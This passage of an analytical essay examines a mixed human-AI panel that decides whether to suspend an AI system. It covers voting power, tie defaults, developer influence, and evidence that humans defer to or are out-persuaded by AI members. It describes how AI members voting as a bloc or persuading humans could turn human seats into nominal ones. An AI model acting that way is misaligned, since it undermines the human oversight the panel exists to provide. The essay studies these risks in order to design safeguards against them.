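The most obvious remedy, requiring three different developers, seems to have only a small effect on accuracy. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus's answers were more like those of Google's Gemini than those of Claude Sonnet, which Anthropic also makes.

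Other studies differ on how much family matters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that handle both images and text, and found a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. At those levels, three members from the same family are worth about 1.3 votes, and choosing them from different families raises that only to about 1.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

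The rule is still worth having because it deals with control as well as accuracy. A developer that supplies all three AI members can change three votes with one round of training. If each member came from a different developer, it would have to persuade two other companies to do the same.

For this reason, the panel should allow each developer only one seat. If it allowed two, and those two members always voted together while everyone else voted independently, the pair would have 10 of 26 decisive positions and each of the other four members would have four. The AI members' combined share of the power would be 54 per cent. That is much closer to half than 70 per cent is, but it is still an advantage that the humans never agreed to.

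Models from different companies can be closely related, because developers often adapt a base model, a general-purpose network that they or someone else has already trained. Nvidia, for example, built Llama 3.3 Nemotron, one of the models that Manrique and colleagues tested, from one of Meta's Llama models. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a basic architecture raised agreement on errors by about eight percentage points, slightly more than sharing a company did. A one-seat limit should therefore apply to each base model as well as to each developer.

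Even disclosing base models would miss some cases. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. The panel's designers would have to test candidate models on the same past cases, with known answers, and reject combinations whose errors overlap too much.

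Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if its effective votes are fewer than half its members. A three-member panel falls below that threshold when the correlation between members is above 0.5. But Kohli's models, with a correlation of 0.39, would pass this test in a group of three and fail it badly in a group of nine. The threshold should therefore be stricter for small panels. A maximum correlation such as 0.2 would make three members worth at least about 2.1 votes, but it might also rule out every combination of capable models now available.

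Picking the most accurate model from each developer could leave the AI side with fewer independent votes. When Kohli did this with the seven developers, the seven models were worth only 1.93 votes, less than the original nine models were worth, because the best models failed on the same hard questions. The designers may have to accept a slightly weaker model that makes different mistakes.

### Updates during a case

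We learn little from testing three models if a developer then replaces one of them. Many AI services update their models on the developer's schedule, and a new version may lean further towards one side. In the 99 cryptocurrency disputes that Wolters Kluwer described, the newer version of Claude sided with the company more often because it more strictly required customers to prove their claims from the documents they had submitted.

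In one dispute, a customer challenged a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. The older version treated this as strong evidence of fraud and found for the customer. The newer version agreed that the company's defence was weak but held that the customer had not proved the claim. If copies of the same model held all three AI seats at M's hearing, a similar update halfway through could turn three votes to suspend M into three votes to let it run.

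The rules should therefore fix each AI member's version, instructions and tools when the case begins. The panel should record all three so that a court can check them later. If a security flaw forces a replacement, the panel could treat it as if a human member had fallen ill and have a substitute hear the evidence again. The developer would have to promise to keep the old version available until the case and any appeal were over, which would cost money.

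Updates could also change the number of voters between cases. If two of the developers merged, or one began to build on the other's base model, the panel might have only two AI voters in its three AI seats. The panel would need to repeat its tests whenever a member changed.

### Who selects the models

The choice of AI members may matter more than any of the votes. In the same set of 99 disputes, ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 and the older version of Claude did so in 14.

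M's developer could get around the tests for correlation by choosing models that already lean its way. Suppose it finds three models from unconnected companies that each vote against suspension in 95 per cent of cases, whatever the evidence. Their votes could be independent of one another, so the correlation between them would be zero. Yet all three would vote against suspension in 86 per cent of cases, which is very close to voting as a bloc. The designers would have to check which way each model leans as well as how similar the models are.

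It would be safest if neither side chose the models. Wolters Kluwer also suggests approved lists of models, and compares a large AI panel to the courts of ancient Athens, which drew jurors by lot. An independent body could keep such a list for the panel of six and draw three models at random after someone brings a case, so that nobody could choose them to suit M.

The draw would still need the limit of one seat per developer. If the list had nine models, three from each of three developers, a random draw without that limit would pick models from three different developers only 32 per cent of the time. The list would also have to be long enough to allow for recusals. If M came from one of those three developers, that developer's models would have to step aside, and the panel could not fill its third AI seat without giving one of the other two developers a second vote.

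## Ties, default outcomes and qualified majorities

Suppose the draw produces three AI members from three developers, none of them related to M. After hearing the evidence, all three think M should keep running, while Ana, Ben and Cara think it should stop. If the motion is to suspend M, it gets three votes, one fewer than it needs, and M keeps running. If the motion is to renew M's permission to operate, it also gets three votes and fails, so M stops. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the motion is worded.

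The default outcome is what happens when a motion fails, including by a tie. It matters less on a court of nine judges, which can't tie when everybody votes. A panel with two equal sides ties whenever the sides disagree, so whoever drafts the motion may in effect decide the case. M's developer would want the panel to vote on suspension, because a tie would leave M in use. The applicants M refused would want it to vote on renewal, because a tie would mean M wasn't renewed.

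The panel's designers should therefore choose the default before any case begins. They could give each model a one-year permit, so that M stops when the year ends unless four members vote to renew it, or they could let M run indefinitely unless four members vote to suspend it.

### Three-to-three splits at the Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law on campaign money, has almost the same voting rule as the panel of six. According to Garrett's *Federal Election Commission* (2025), the commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most important actions need four votes. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress wanted to guard against partisan enforcement. The default outcome is inaction, because the commission cannot investigate a campaign unless four members agree.

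In 2008–09 the commission deadlocked in about 13 per cent of enforcement cases and 17 per cent of requests for legal advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* (2009). In every deadlock, the members voted in party blocs.

Later figures look much worse, but they depend on what is counted. The FEC examined 451 cases that its members had discussed in closed session and completed by May 2023. In 64 per cent, at least one vote had ended without four members on the same side. Some of those votes were 2–2 because seats were empty, and a case with one split vote can still end in agreement. In an earlier FEC response to Congress, two commissioners counted 269 cases with a split vote over eight years. That was about half of the cases members had discussed in closed session, but only a third of all the cases the commission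 had completed.

Some deadlocks concerned serious allegations. The Investigative Reporting Workshop describes a 2016 case in which the commission split over whether to investigate an attempt by the Trump campaign to solicit money from foreign nationals. The Workshop found the same lax enforcement when the candidates were Democrats.

Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) covers a congressional hearing at which the parties disagreed about whether the gridlock was a fault. M's developer could likewise call a 3–3 split a sensible safeguard, while the applicants called it a failure to protect them.

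The commission's default is fairer than the panel's would be, though. Both parties have candidates who face accusations, so a rule that favours the accused sometimes helps each party. The accused before the panel is always an AI system, so if the panel votes on suspension, every tie between the two groups favours the AI side by leaving the system running.

A failed vote can also leave a case undecided. Litigants have accused the FEC of holding cases open instead of dismissing them. In a filing quoted in a 2022 FEC statement, the commission's lawyers replied that the litigants had named only seven such cases, while the commission had closed at least 594 in about four years. The panel's rules should still specify what happens to a case when a motion fails, because M's developer and its customers need to know whether they can rely on M next month.

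### Comparing the voting rules

Changing the threshold or adding a tie-break changes each member's power. The table gives each member's share of the decisive positions (the Banzhaf index), again treating the AI members as a bloc and the humans as independent. The last column gives the number of vote combinations that pass a motion.

| Rule | AI bloc | Each human | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
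| Four of six | 70% | 10% | 7 of 16 |
| Four of six, with a human chair's casting vote on ties | 50% | 16.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Neutral seventh member, four of seven | 64% | 9% | 16 of 32 |
| Five of six, or a majority within each group | 40% | 20% | 4 of 16 |
| Unanimity | 25% | 25% | 1 of 16 |

The four-of-six rule gives the bloc seven of the ten decisive positions, because it needs only one human.

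A casting vote is an extra vote that one member uses to break a tie. If Ana chairs the panel and has one, the three humans can pass a motion without the bloc. The bloc is then no longer decisive when everyone supports a motion, which leaves it with six decisive positions. Each human has two, one as the bloc's only ally and one when all three humans support a motion that the bloc opposes. The bloc therefore has six of the 12 decisive positions.

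Ana gains no more from her casting vote than Ben or Cara do, because the panel ties only when all three humans oppose the AI bloc. If any of them sides with the bloc, there is no tie to break. If the AI members voted independently, Ana would have a third of the voting power and everyone else about 13 per cent each.

With a neutral seventh member, the bloc can pass a motion with the support of any one of the other four members, who can pass one without the bloc only if they all agree. The bloc is decisive in 14 of the 15 combinations that include it and at least one other member, the exception being the one in which all seven agree. The neutral member and each human are decisive twice, so the bloc holds 14 of the 22 decisive positions and each of the others holds 9 per cent. The neutral member can vote every time or only on ties with the same effect, because a seventh vote changes the result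 only when the other six split evenly.

If a motion needs five votes, it passes only with the support of the bloc and at least two humans. Four combinations meet this threshold, and the bloc is decisive in all of them. Ana, Ben and Cara are each decisive in the two where exactly one other human votes in favour, so the bloc holds four of the ten decisive positions. A concurrent majority, which requires a majority within each group, gives the same result because the bloc always supplies all three AI votes or none. If the AI members vote independently, two humans and two AI members could pass a motion under a concurrent majority but not under the five-vote rule.

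Under unanimity, only one combination of votes passes a motion, and everyone is decisive in it. The humans together therefore hold 75 per cent of the power, but this does not show that unanimity is the best rule for them, because the index measures how power is divided and not how much there is. Ana's chance of being decisive is one in eight, the same as under the four-of-six rule. Her share is larger only because the bloc's chance has fallen from seven in eight to one in eight. The bloc can still defeat any motion it dislikes.

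### A chair who breaks ties

Germany has used a casting vote on boards with two equal sides for half a century. Under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), a company with more than 2,000 employees must have a supervisory board with as many employee representatives as shareholder representatives. Each side has six members in the smaller of these companies and ten in the largest. The board appoints the company's managers.

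The law treats the two sides differently in choosing a chair. The board first tries to elect a chair and vice-chair by a two-thirds majority. If that fails, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the employees' representatives choose the vice-chair. When a vote ties, the board votes again, and if it ties a second time, the chair gets an extra vote, which the vice-chair never gets. So if each side votes as a bloc and the shareholders hold the chair, the shareholders win every contested vote despite having only half the seats.

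This vote can matter even if the chair rarely uses it. In Sekanina and Bacinski's (2021) survey, *I.M.U.-Aufsichtsrätebefragung 2019/2020*, a clear majority of supervisory board members thought it considerably weakened the employees' position, mainly by serving as a threat. An employee representative who expects to lose a second vote has good reason to accept a poor compromise before the first.

Even so, many companies seem to prefer not to have such a board. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), a foundation with ties to trade unions, found that 67.5 per cent of companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany had one in 2019, and 60.5 per cent did in 2022. Employee seats may therefore give some influence even without the deciding vote, perhaps because employees get information and can argue before the board decides. Companies might also just want to avoid the cost and trouble of elections.

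The panel of six would need a rule on who may chair it. A human chair's casting vote cuts the bloc's power from 70 to 50 per cent, but an AI chair's would raise it to 100 per cent. The bloc could then use its three votes and the casting vote to pass anything it wanted and defeat anything the humans proposed. If all six members elected the chair by a two-thirds majority, the bloc and one human could elect an AI chair. The rules should reserve the chair for a human chosen by the human members.

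The panel should not copy the German quorum rule either. A German board can meet if half its members take part, and it decides most matters by a majority of the votes cast. If Ana, Ben and Cara all missed a meeting of the panel, those rules would let the three AI members decide the case on their own. Even if only one human abstained, the three AI members, voting together, would win by three votes to two. Requiring four votes, however many members attend, prevents both outcomes.

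If a human holds the casting vote, every member is again right 80 per cent of the time and the AI members are identical copies, the panel makes the right decision in 89.6 per cent of cases, whichever way the motion is worded. Three humans deciding by majority would be right equally often, so adding the AI votes would change which cases the panel got wrong but not how many. The two rates are equal at any level of accuracy that all the members share.

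### A neutral member

Germany has an older and more even-handed arrangement for coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951) gives each side five seats on an 11-member board. The board nominates the last member, who must have the support of at least three members from each side.

The Act also has rules intended to keep the 11th member independent. This person must not work for a union, an employers' association or the company, have represented or worked for such an association in the past year, or have a significant economic interest in the company.

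If the two sides can't agree, each elects two people to a conciliation committee, which has a month to propose three candidates. The body that formally elects the board, normally the shareholders' meeting, picks one of them or explains why none is suitable. A court can review that refusal, and if the court upholds it, the committee proposes three more candidates. If the electing body also rejects those and the court agrees, that body may choose someone itself. The shareholders therefore have the last word, but only after a long process of justifying their refusals, which most people would rather avoid by compromising.

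In France, disputes between employees and employers go to labour courts made up of equal numbers of lay judges from the two sides, usually two from each. If they tie, they hear the case again with a professional judge in the chair. Most cases never need the professional judge, which shows that equal sides do not have to deadlock when members are willing to apply the same law. But tied cases have often waited much longer for their second hearing than the month that the Labour Code allows.

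Three of the nine members of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal are neutral. The two countries set it up in The Hague in 1981 to settle claims from the Iranian revolution and the hostage crisis. Each country appoints three members, and those six choose the neutral members from other countries. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses. Most cases went to groups of three, with one member from each country and a neutral chair.

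The tribunal has closed more than 3,900 cases this way, between two governments that barely spoke to each other. But a neutral chair still needed one more vote, and American members sometimes wrote that they were supporting awards they thought too low in order to form a majority. Neutral members were also not always safe from the parties' anger. In 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, and the tribunal had to halt its hearings.

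Several neutral members would dilute a bloc more than one would. If the panel of six added three neutral members and required five votes out of nine, the AI bloc's share of the voting power would be 45 per cent, compared with 64 per cent with one neutral member. Even 45 per cent is well above the bloc's one-third share of the seats.

However, a neutral member added to the panel of six would have to be neutral between humans and AI systems, despite being one or the other. Whichever group the new member belonged to would have four of the seven votes and could pass a motion without any support from the other group. Someone can be neutral between M's developer and the refused applicants, and tests like those in the 1951 Act could help to find them. But then the panel would be fair because its deciding member was independent of both parties, and it's hard to see what the equal split between humans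 and AI systems would add.

### Higher thresholds for permission and suspension

Designers who worry about giving AI members too much power may want to require more than four votes. A threshold above half of the votes is called a qualified majority. A higher threshold makes the default outcome harder to change, so whether it helps the human members depends on what the panel is voting on.

If M needs five of the six votes to keep its permission, any two members can stop it by voting against it. Ben and Cara could do this even if Ana and all three AI members supported M. Under the four-of-six rule, they would need a third vote. The higher threshold protects people whom M might harm, because M cannot operate if two humans vote against it.

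If suspending M takes five votes, any two AI members could block the suspension and keep M running, even if all three humans wanted it to stop. Under the four-of-six rule, all three AI members would have to vote together to block it.

The effect on accuracy is large. The figures again assume 80 per cent accuracy and identical AI members.

| What the panel votes on | Stops M when it should | Lets M run when it should |
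|---|---|---|
| Suspension, four votes needed | 79.4% | 90.2% |
| Renewal, four votes needed | 90.2% | 79.4% |
| Suspension, five votes needed | 71.7% | 97.9% |
| Renewal, five votes needed | 97.9% | 71.7% |

With a five-vote rule, the panel would miss about 28 of every 100 harmful models if it voted on suspension, but only two if it voted on renewal. However, if it voted on renewal, it would also refuse permission to about 28 of every 100 safe models. Whoever chooses the motion therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which error to treat as worse.

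Stopping M is not always the cautious choice. If M handles every housing benefit application in a city and there is no backup, refusing to renew its permission could leave thousands of people waiting for money. A default that stops M protects applicants only if the government keeps enough caseworkers, or another system, ready to do the work.

A concurrent majority has similar effects and makes the AI veto more explicit. By withholding its support, either group can stop M if the vote is on renewal, or keep M running if the vote is on suspension. On a panel that votes on suspension, the applicants would therefore be protected only if the AI members agreed, even though the rule sounds as if it protects both groups.

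Requiring unanimity has even more extreme effects. If renewal had to be unanimous, the panel would almost never allow a harmful model to run, but any one member could stop a safe one. If suspension had to be unanimous, a single human member who owned shares in M's developer could keep M running, and the panel would stop M in only 41 per cent of the cases in which it should.

The 1951 Act gives employees a more limited veto. The company must have a labour director on its management board, and Eurofound notes that nobody can take the post if most of the employee representatives vote against them. The veto covers the appointment that concerns employees most, but not the company's whole management. A veto over M's deletion but not its suspension would be limited in the same way.

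### Letting two humans suspend M

A high threshold is safer for permission than for suspension, so designers could use different rules for the two. For example, any two humans could suspend M, while renewing its yearly permission would require a concurrent majority (at least two humans and at least two AI members).

In March, Ben and Cara vote to suspend M for refusing applicants with small pensions. Ana and the three AI members vote to let it run, but M stops even though four of the six members support it. By December the developer has fixed the fault, and the panel votes on renewal. All three humans vote in favour and all three AI members vote against, so M stays off. M can run only if most of the humans and most of the AI members accept it at renewal, and no two humans vote to suspend it afterwards.

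This arrangement lets the humans act quickly when M is hurting people, and the AI members can still refuse permission if they find a danger the humans missed. When deciding on suspensions, the panel would be as accurate as three humans alone, stopping 89.6 per cent of the models it should stop.

But the two groups no longer have equal power, although each still holds half the seats. On a motion to suspend, the most urgent question, each human has a third of the power. The AI members have none and can only advise, because no AI vote can change the result. If they vote as a bloc, they keep 40 per cent of the power over renewal.

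The AI members' remaining power is also odd for anyone who thinks AI systems deserve votes to protect their interests. The AI members can stop M by refusing to renew its permission, but they can never protect it from suspension, because Ben and Cara could suspend M on Tuesday even if the AI members had helped to renew it on Monday. The rules could require new evidence for a suspension soon after renewal, but then someone would have to decide whether the evidence was new, and if all six members voted on that, the AI members could regain their veto.

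One way to restore equality would be to let any two AI members suspend M as well. Either group could then stop M, but AI members would gain the power to switch off other AI systems without human agreement, which few people who want AI seats seem likely to want them for. A rival developer's models could use that power against M, and a fault that two AI members shared could shut down a service that every human on the panel thought was safe.

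The case for the unequal rule is that wrongly leaving M running can do more harm than wrongly suspending it. If the panel suspends M by mistake, the developer loses money and its customers are disrupted, but the developer can turn M back on. If the panel wrongly leaves M running, some applicants may lose their homes. This is a good reason to let humans act alone, provided that somebody else can process the applications. But a defender of full parity who accepts it must give up equal power over suspension.

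### Urgent orders and deadlines

M may do harm while a full hearing is under way. Suppose M refuses 2,000 applications a week and an early sample suggests that one refusal in ten is wrong. If the hearing takes six weeks, M will wrongly refuse about 1,200 people before the panel votes.

The panel therefore needs a way to make interim orders. A simple version would let any one human member suspend M for 14 days, after which the full panel would have to vote. But that vote also needs a default for ties. If the order lapses on a tie, the AI bloc can restart M after 14 days even if all three humans still object. If the order stays in force until four members vote to lift it, three humans can make the suspension permanent, and the developer never gets a ruling on whether M did anything wrong.

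It would be better to limit what the first order can do. The panel could let M keep approving applications but require every refusal to go to a caseworker. This would stop most of the harm, applicants with straightforward claims would still get their money, and M would not have to shut down. AI members that opposed a suspension might well vote for this. If that were not enough, the panel could allow one full suspension for a fixed period and then send the case to a court.

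French labour courts also have panels for urgent orders, usually with one judge from each side. If the two disagree, a professional judge joins them. This model is useful because neither side can win just by holding out until the emergency has passed.

Deadlines work only if somebody can act when the panel misses them. Under the 1976 Act, a German board that fails to appoint a manager by a two-thirds majority must hear from a conciliation committee within a month. It can then appoint the manager by a majority of all its members. If that fails too, the chair has a casting vote in the next round, so the board can reach a decision even if conciliation does not produce agreement.

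The FEC shows what can happen when the process has no such ending. It lost its fourth commissioner at the end of April 2025, and by October it had only two left, both Democrats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported that it had not resolved a single enforcement case since May 2025. In the 12 months before that, it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog had grown from 154 to 307 cases in a year.

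Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported on 2 December that the full Senate was about to vote on two Republican nominees, so the Federal Election Commission may soon be able to act again. By then, nearly a third of its backlog was close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. A campaign that broke the law could escape a penalty without the commission holding a vote, even a tied one.

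The panel of six would be just as vulnerable if the AI members' developers withdrew them during M's hearing. It needs substitutes ready to take over at short notice, and a rule that a developer cannot save a model by removing a panel member. Lowering the threshold whenever a seat is empty would be riskier, because one side could then gain power by driving out the other side's members.

The default determines who gains from delay. If M keeps running until four members suspend it, its developer gains from every postponement. If M's permission expires at the end of the year, delay helps the people who want it stopped. A deadline should therefore allow a short extension on fixed terms, so that a scheduling problem doesn't decide whether M keeps running.

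### Taking a tie to court

If the panel ties twice, it could send the case to a court. This would resolve the deadlock, but a judge would then decide instead of the panel. AI members who voted together against a suspension could delay it by a few months, but could prevent it only if the judge agreed with them. They would have less power than their seats suggest, but more than advisers, because they could force the other side to make its case again in public.

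The court's task has to be clear. If it may only check whether the panel followed its own procedure, it will often find that the panel did. The tie will then stand, and the default will determine whether M keeps running. To break the tie, the court must be able to decide whether M should be running. Judges may not know enough about AI systems to do this well, so they might need to appoint their own expert or send the technical questions to a regulator.

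German coal and steel law gives the court a narrower task, which suits it better. The court decides only whether the electing body had a good reason to reject the committee's three candidates for neutral board member, and does not choose the member. The panel could use a similar step for a disputed interim order by asking a court whether there was enough evidence of harm to justify keeping M off until the full hearing.

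A tie must not stop a case from going to court. If the panel had to vote on whether to refer the case, the AI bloc could defeat that motion too, so the right to go to court should belong to the parties or to any two members. The panel also needs someone who can defend its decisions. The FEC said in an April 2026 court filing that it needs four votes to defend itself in certain lawsuits over its handling of complaints, and that it did not have four members. Under the same rule, three panel members who disliked a decision could stop the panel from defending it.

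### Who may change the rules

All these protections do little if the panel can easily remove them. Suppose it can amend its own rules by four votes. The AI members persuade Cara that suspensions are too disruptive, and together they raise the threshold for suspending M from four votes to five. A year later, Cara regrets it. The panel can still restore the old rule by four votes, but the three humans need a fourth vote from the AI members, who vote as a bloc.

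The same four votes could change the default from stopping M to letting it run, give the chair to an AI member or remove the limit of one seat per developer. Requiring five votes for amendments would make these changes harder, but it would also make mistakes in the original rules harder to correct. If those rules gave the AI members a veto over suspension, they could use their votes to block its removal indefinitely.

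It would be safer if the panel could not change its main rules. Under the 1976 Act, a German supervisory board can adopt its own rules of procedure, but these cannot override the Act's provisions on choosing the chair, breaking ties or appointing managers. At the FEC, Garrett explains, a statute similarly fixes the four-vote requirement, while the commission wrote its own procedure for when too few members remain to act.

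The panel could decide how long hearings last and how members ask for evidence. The law or contract that created the panel should set the number of seats, the thresholds, the default outcomes and the limits on who may chair. If a legislature created the panel, it should make any changes to these rules. If M's developer and an association of benefit claimants created it by contract, both should have to agree to changes, because a developer that could amend the contract alone could change the threshold once it was losing.

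Changes should also apply only to cases that begin afterwards. Otherwise a legislature under pressure to save a popular model or get rid of an unpopular one could switch the motion from renewal to suspension, or the reverse, the day before the vote.

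## How human seats can become nominal

Rules that the panel cannot change still don't guarantee its human members any influence. For example, a rule that lets any two humans suspend M protects applicants only when two humans are willing to disagree with the AI members. If Ana, Ben and Cara almost always vote as the AI members do, their seats are nominal, meaning that each member has a formal vote that almost never affects the result.

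Green (2021) described an earlier form of this problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The policies are based on the assumption that people can do this, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. Such policies can also help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm an algorithm does, presumably because a person was officially in charge.

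### Deference to AI colleagues

An AI member may have read every log M has produced, so a human often has good reason to trust its view of the facts. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated systems too much, even when other evidence contradicts them.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, which the radiologists were free to ignore. In 12 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

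Other research finds smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26 per cent more likely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the advice, while studies of experts doing realistic tasks found weak evidence of bias or none. Like radiologists, the panel's human members would have more at stake than online workers, but that may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

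Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. Each person identified a target in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, though the study cannot show that their training was the reason.

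More reliable AI members could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A human member who has seen the AI members get 50 cases right has less reason to check the next one.

Three AI members who agree may also put pressure on a human to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) warns that such pressure from several AI advisers can make people's decisions less accurate. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews experiments with groups of robots, which had mixed results. One found no significant conformity, another found that people conformed, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. In a further experiment, watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's preferences more than hearing the robot's case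 directly. Seeing one AI member persuade another might therefore sway Cara more than a speech addressed to her.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also trust automated systems too little. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

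Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They found that the tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often overrode them. It is unclear whether those overrides made the decisions better or worse.

The judges may have had good reason. In studies, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge may also have information about a defendant that the tool lacks. But even advice that people like may not change what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice affected people's choices when rewards depended on those choices.

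This evidence weakens the case for replacing AI votes with AI advice. However, unlike a numerical risk score on a form, an AI adviser on the panel could answer questions and point to the evidence.

### Persuasion in deliberation

The ability to argue back is also a source of power. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

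Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 4.6 points less than the AI systems did, although the debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34 per cent after talking to a human. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all initially oppose renewing M's permission, and each has an independent 48 per cent chance of changing sides. Under the four-of-six rule, the AI bloc needs only one of them, and has an 86 per cent chance (1 − 0.52³) of getting at least one. Under a concurrent majority, it needs at least two, and its chance falls to 47 per cent.

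Those figures are probably too high for a real hearing. The people in the experiment had no responsibility for the outcome and heard only one side, while panel members would hear from applicants too. The AI systems' advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

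The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This is a particular problem for a panel that has to establish facts. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. Most of the persuasive effect wore off within ten months, but the panel would have voted long before then.

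*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of people and AI agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. They worked in random pairs and saw each other's descriptions after each round. When half the group were agents, as on an equal-seat panel, the humans moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards theirs. The group also agreed less by the end than an all-human group did. When a third of the group were agents, they supplied 61 per cent of the words in the final descriptions.

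Chen and colleagues then told the agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. This weakened agreement further, but it more than doubled the agents' influence over the ideas in the final descriptions relative to their influence over the wording. A developer could give its panel member the same instruction. However, describing a shape is very different from judging evidence, and nobody in the game had to vote.

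### AI-prepared files and heavy caseloads

AI systems can influence a case before the panel discusses it. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator already gives its human arbitrator summaries and a draft award. If a panel's AI members prepare the file in the same way, the human members may never learn about a problem that the summary leaves out.

Checking a summary takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong one when correcting it took extra work. If Cara reads in a summary that M rarely refuses people with small pensions, she can accept the claim in a second or spend two days checking it against M's logs.

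Asking the AI members to explain themselves may not help. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. Fluent AI help can also make people feel they understand a subject when they have learned very little. A reference to the exact log entry would therefore help Cara more than a well-written paragraph of reasons.

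She also needs time to look up the entry. Suppose the panel reviews individual refusals, and 100 applicants appeal each week. If each human member works 40 hours a week, she has 24 minutes per case. If reading a file properly takes two hours, she can read only 20 and must rely on summaries for the other 80.

Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that people who review automated decisions, such as bans on Gmail accounts, "are on a tight schedule". *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the evidence on time pressure and automation bias ambiguous. A rushed panel member might defer to the AI, or might distrust it and follow a first impression, but either way the member has not examined the case.

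AI can also reduce the number of people who might spot a mistake. Kahn and colleagues describe American units using Maven, a military targeting system, with only 20 staff. These units performed about as well as an Iraq War unit that had needed more than 2,000.

### Members the developer appoints or pays

If M's developer could choose the human members, it could weaken their oversight without bribing them. In the experiment with 2,784 people, those who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily misled than experienced ones. The developer could appoint newcomers who are enthusiastic about AI and defend each choice as reasonable.

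Pay can have a similar effect. If human members receive £200 per case, someone who reads the file for two hours earns £100 an hour, while someone who approves the AI members' draft in ten minutes earns £1,200 an hour. If the developer also decides whose contract to renew, a member who often votes against the developer may worry about losing the job.

The closest evidence on appointment comes from survey experiments by Puig and Strezhnev, in which arbitrators tended to favour whoever had appointed them, although Rogers disputes most research of this kind. The risk to the panel is greater if the same developer also supplies the AI members. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it argues for. The developer could then control both the argument Cara hears and her pay.

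### How deference changes the vote

Suppose all three AI members vote to renew M's permission. Each human follows them with probability d, and otherwise votes by tossing a fair coin. The probability that a human votes against renewal is then

q = (1 − d) / 2

Under the four-of-six rule, renewal fails only if all three humans vote against it, which has probability q³. Under a concurrent majority, it fails if at least two humans vote against it, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. The first term covers the three ways exactly two humans can oppose renewal.

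If d is 0.5, for example, q is 0.25, and renewal fails in 1.6 per cent of cases under the four-of-six rule and 15.6 per cent under a concurrent majority.

A coin toss is a poor model of someone who has studied the evidence, so the last two columns of the table cover a case in which M is harmful, the AI members wrongly support it, and a human who doesn't follow them is right 80 per cent of the time. In this case, q = 0.8(1 − d).

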